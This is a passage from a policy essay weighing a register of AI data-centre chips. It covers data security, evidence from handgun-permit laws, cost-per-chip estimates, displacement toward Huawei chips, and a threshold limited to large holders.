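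Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators collect as little as possible, use secure channels and restrict who can see the data. They also point to methods that could tell a regulator only whether a computation had complied with the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. For a register, some simple measures would help more in the near term:

- An ordinary user, such as a customs officer, can look up one serial number at a time but cannot download the list.
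- The system logs every search, and somebody outside the agency reviews the log.
- The agency stores street addresses separately from owners' names and chip counts.
- The public gets national totals only, so that nobody builds a website on top of the real records, as California did.

The law would also have to stop the agency itself from releasing the data, because compensating a firm afterwards would not make its information secret again. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already shields licence applications from freedom-of-information requests. If the government promised secrecy and then published a firm's trade secrets, it might owe compensation under Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), in which the Supreme Court treated such secrets as property.

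### Evidence from gun permits

Even if all of this is true, a register might not change anything. Nobody has run one for AI chips, so the nearest evidence comes from laws that require a permit to buy a handgun.

Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in October 1995. Buyers had to pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training. *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart, Vernick and Webster, 2015) compared the state with a weighted average of other states whose homicide rate had tracked Connecticut's before the law. Over the first ten years, gun homicides in Connecticut were about 40 percent lower than in that average, while homicides by other means did not fall in the same way. Rhode Island made up most of the average, so a few unusual years there could have distorted the estimate.

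Missouri did the opposite in August 2007, when it repealed its requirement that handgun buyers get a permit from the local sheriff. *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) compared the change in Missouri with changes in other states, adjusting for unemployment, poverty, policing and other gun laws. It estimated that gun homicides were 23 percent higher from 2008 to 2010 than they would have been with the permits. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt and colleagues, 2020) followed both states for longer.

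| State | Study | Gun homicide | Gun suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, after adopting permits | Rudolph and colleagues | −40% | Not studied |
| Connecticut, after adopting permits | McCourt and colleagues | −28% | −33% |
| Missouri, after repealing permits | Webster and colleagues | +23% | Not studied |
| Missouri, after repealing permits | McCourt and colleagues | +47% | +23% |

The estimated effects are in the same direction but vary widely in size, and they come from one adoption and one repeal of a permit law. Several researchers worked on more than one of the studies. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that regularly reviews gun-policy studies, does not give its highest rating to the evidence that permit laws reduce homicide.

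These studies are better evidence about licensing than about registration. In both states an official could turn a buyer away, and many buyers had to apply in person, which probably discouraged people from buying guns for somebody else. Officials also kept some records, but the studies cannot separate the effect of the records from that of the permits. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent benefit in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to more sales without requiring a permit.

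Research on Canada comes closer to testing registration, though the 1995 Firearms Act introduced new licences as well as registration. Langmann (2012) found that the country's gun laws had no significant effect on homicide, while Blais, Gagné and Linteau (2011) found a decline in homicide after the Act. With results this mixed, nobody can promise that registration alone would achieve much.

Little of this transfers directly to chips. A homicide rate reflects the decisions of millions of people, whereas a few well-funded groups appear to account for much of the known chip smuggling. The effect on front buyers may carry over, however. After Missouri's repeal, the share of crime guns recovered in the state that had also been sold there rose from a little over half to around 70 percent, as one would expect if front purchases had become easier. A company that buys chips for a hidden customer is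 also a front buyer, and checking who controls it before the sale would make such purchases harder. This is another reason to prefer licensing, or at least a compulsory identity check, to a register that only lists owners.

The strongest case for a chip register is that investigators could see which company last had a missing chip, as someone eventually could with Megaspeed's equipment. That case doesn't depend on any of these studies. But a register helps only if somebody uses the information, and US officials had detailed opioid data for years without using it.

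### What it would cost and who would pay

Convergence Analysis expected registering new chips to be cheap but gave no figure. It also thought that a register would not slow innovation by itself, since it restricts nobody. No detailed public estimate of a full register's cost seems to exist, so the best available approach is to estimate the most it could cost and still be worthwhile.

Suppose the agency employs 160 people, 100 of them inspectors, at $250,000 a year each including travel, and spends another $20 million a year on software and security. The government would then spend $60 million a year. Suppose also that 2,000 companies have to report and each spends $100,000 a year doing so, for a total of $200 million. The combined cost would be $260 million a year, about 0.2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. Companies would bear more than three-quarters of that cost, and their share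 would not appear in government budgets.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. If nearly all of them reached China in 2024 and 2025, an average of about 330,000 arrived each year.

| Reduction in diversion | H100-equivalents kept from smugglers each year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,300 | $79,000 |
| 5% | 16,500 | $16,000 |
| 10% | 33,000 | $7,900 |
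| 25% | 82,500 | $3,200 |

If the register reduced smuggling by 10 percent, keeping each H100-equivalent from smugglers would cost less than a quarter of an H100's release price, but at 1 percent it would cost more than the price of two H100s. The staffing and compliance figures are assumptions, and a government that ordered software too early could repeat Canada's overrun. Still, in this calculation the cost per chip depends much more on how well the register works than on whether it costs $200 million or $400 million.

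A fee could cover the government's share. If makers sold 10 million chips a year, a $6 fee on each chip would raise the $60 million, and buyers would hardly notice it. The duty to register would still need a separate legal basis, as the dispute over the $0 gun tax showed.

The reporting cost would fall unevenly. At $100,000 a year, it would be 0.03 percent of what the chips cost at release for a neocloud with 10,000 H100s, but 29 percent for a laboratory with ten. Tech Policy Press makes a related complaint about location tracking, which it expects to burden responsible companies while experienced smugglers continue. The complaint partly applies to a register too, though a compliant seller would benefit if rivals could no longer profit from ignoring smuggling.

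### Buyers who go elsewhere

The displacement argument is that buyers who dislike the register can turn to chips it doesn't cover, and that better methods may let them manage with fewer chips.

Chinese developers are already turning to other chips. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues warned that denying China advanced chips would give it more reason to build a supply chain without US involvement, which would reduce what anyone could govern through chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia there, at least nominally, but its chips are still considerably slower. According to Huawei's published plans, the Ascend 950, due in 2026, will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is about half an H100's TPP and less than a quarter of a B200's.

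But export controls and China's own industrial policy caused this shift, not registration. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for China. A register takes no chips away from lawful buyers, so it gives them a much weaker reason to switch. Outside China, buyers who switched to avoid some paperwork would also risk worse legal trouble, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export rules. The buyers most likely to leave are those with something to hide, and they would have slower chips.

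The register would still miss whatever they bought instead, which matters mainly if it has to serve a treaty.

The premise that AI will need fewer chips is partly right. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts gains in the efficiency of AI methods at around 400 percent a year. If that means the same result needs a quarter of the previous year's computing power, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would need 2,500 in a year, 625 in two and about 160 in three. In two years, its developer would need fewer than the 758 H100s at which the November 2026 rule on remote access applies.

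But AI developers have used the savings to build more capable models, and sales of computing power have kept growing rapidly. Sastry and colleagues explain this by distinguishing absolute from relative capability. A given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, but the most capable models of the day should still need enormous clusters for as long as extra computing power improves them. A register of large holdings therefore remains useful for watching the leading developers but becomes steadily less useful for containing any particular danger. Developers can also spread their work over many small sites, which makes a threshold for single sites less reliable.

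Some dangerous work does not need a large cluster. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A hundred H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do that in about a month. In another case cited by Sastry and colleagues, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one GPU and $200. No plausible chip register would catch either project, so other laws have to deal with them.

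### If only large commercial holders had to register

Sastry and colleagues would leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing out of any controls. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A law that followed this advice could, for example, cover only companies with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents.

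The premises about individuals would mostly no longer apply. Officials would have no list of hobbyists, campaign groups or universities with a few servers, and no reason to enter anyone's home. After Shultz, companies would be unlikely to defeat a duty to report in court. A government determined to control these companies could already find most of their chips. Reporting would cost very little compared with the price of a thousand H100s.

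The tenants' privacy would be no safer, because the largest chip holders are the cloud companies that serve them. The security argument would be nearly as strong, because a leak would expose fewer companies but still include those that spies and competitors care about most.

The threshold would strengthen the argument that a register achieves too little. The largest holders are the least likely to smuggle chips, while a trader that never held more than 400 H100s at once could move thousands through its warehouse in a year without registering. As methods improved, increasingly capable projects could also stay below the threshold each year. Ball favours regulating companies over models because thresholds for models go out of date quickly, and a threshold for chip holdings would have the same problem unless somebody revised it. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year.

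Making resellers register from the first chip would close this gap without bringing individuals back in. Resellers have chosen a trade in which buyers and tax authorities already expect invoices, so they have a weaker claim to privacy than hobbyists. But a small reseller would face the same fixed cost as a much larger firm. A $100,000 reporting bill would put a reseller that handles only 20 chips a year out of business, so the agency would need to offer small traders a form that takes minutes to complete.
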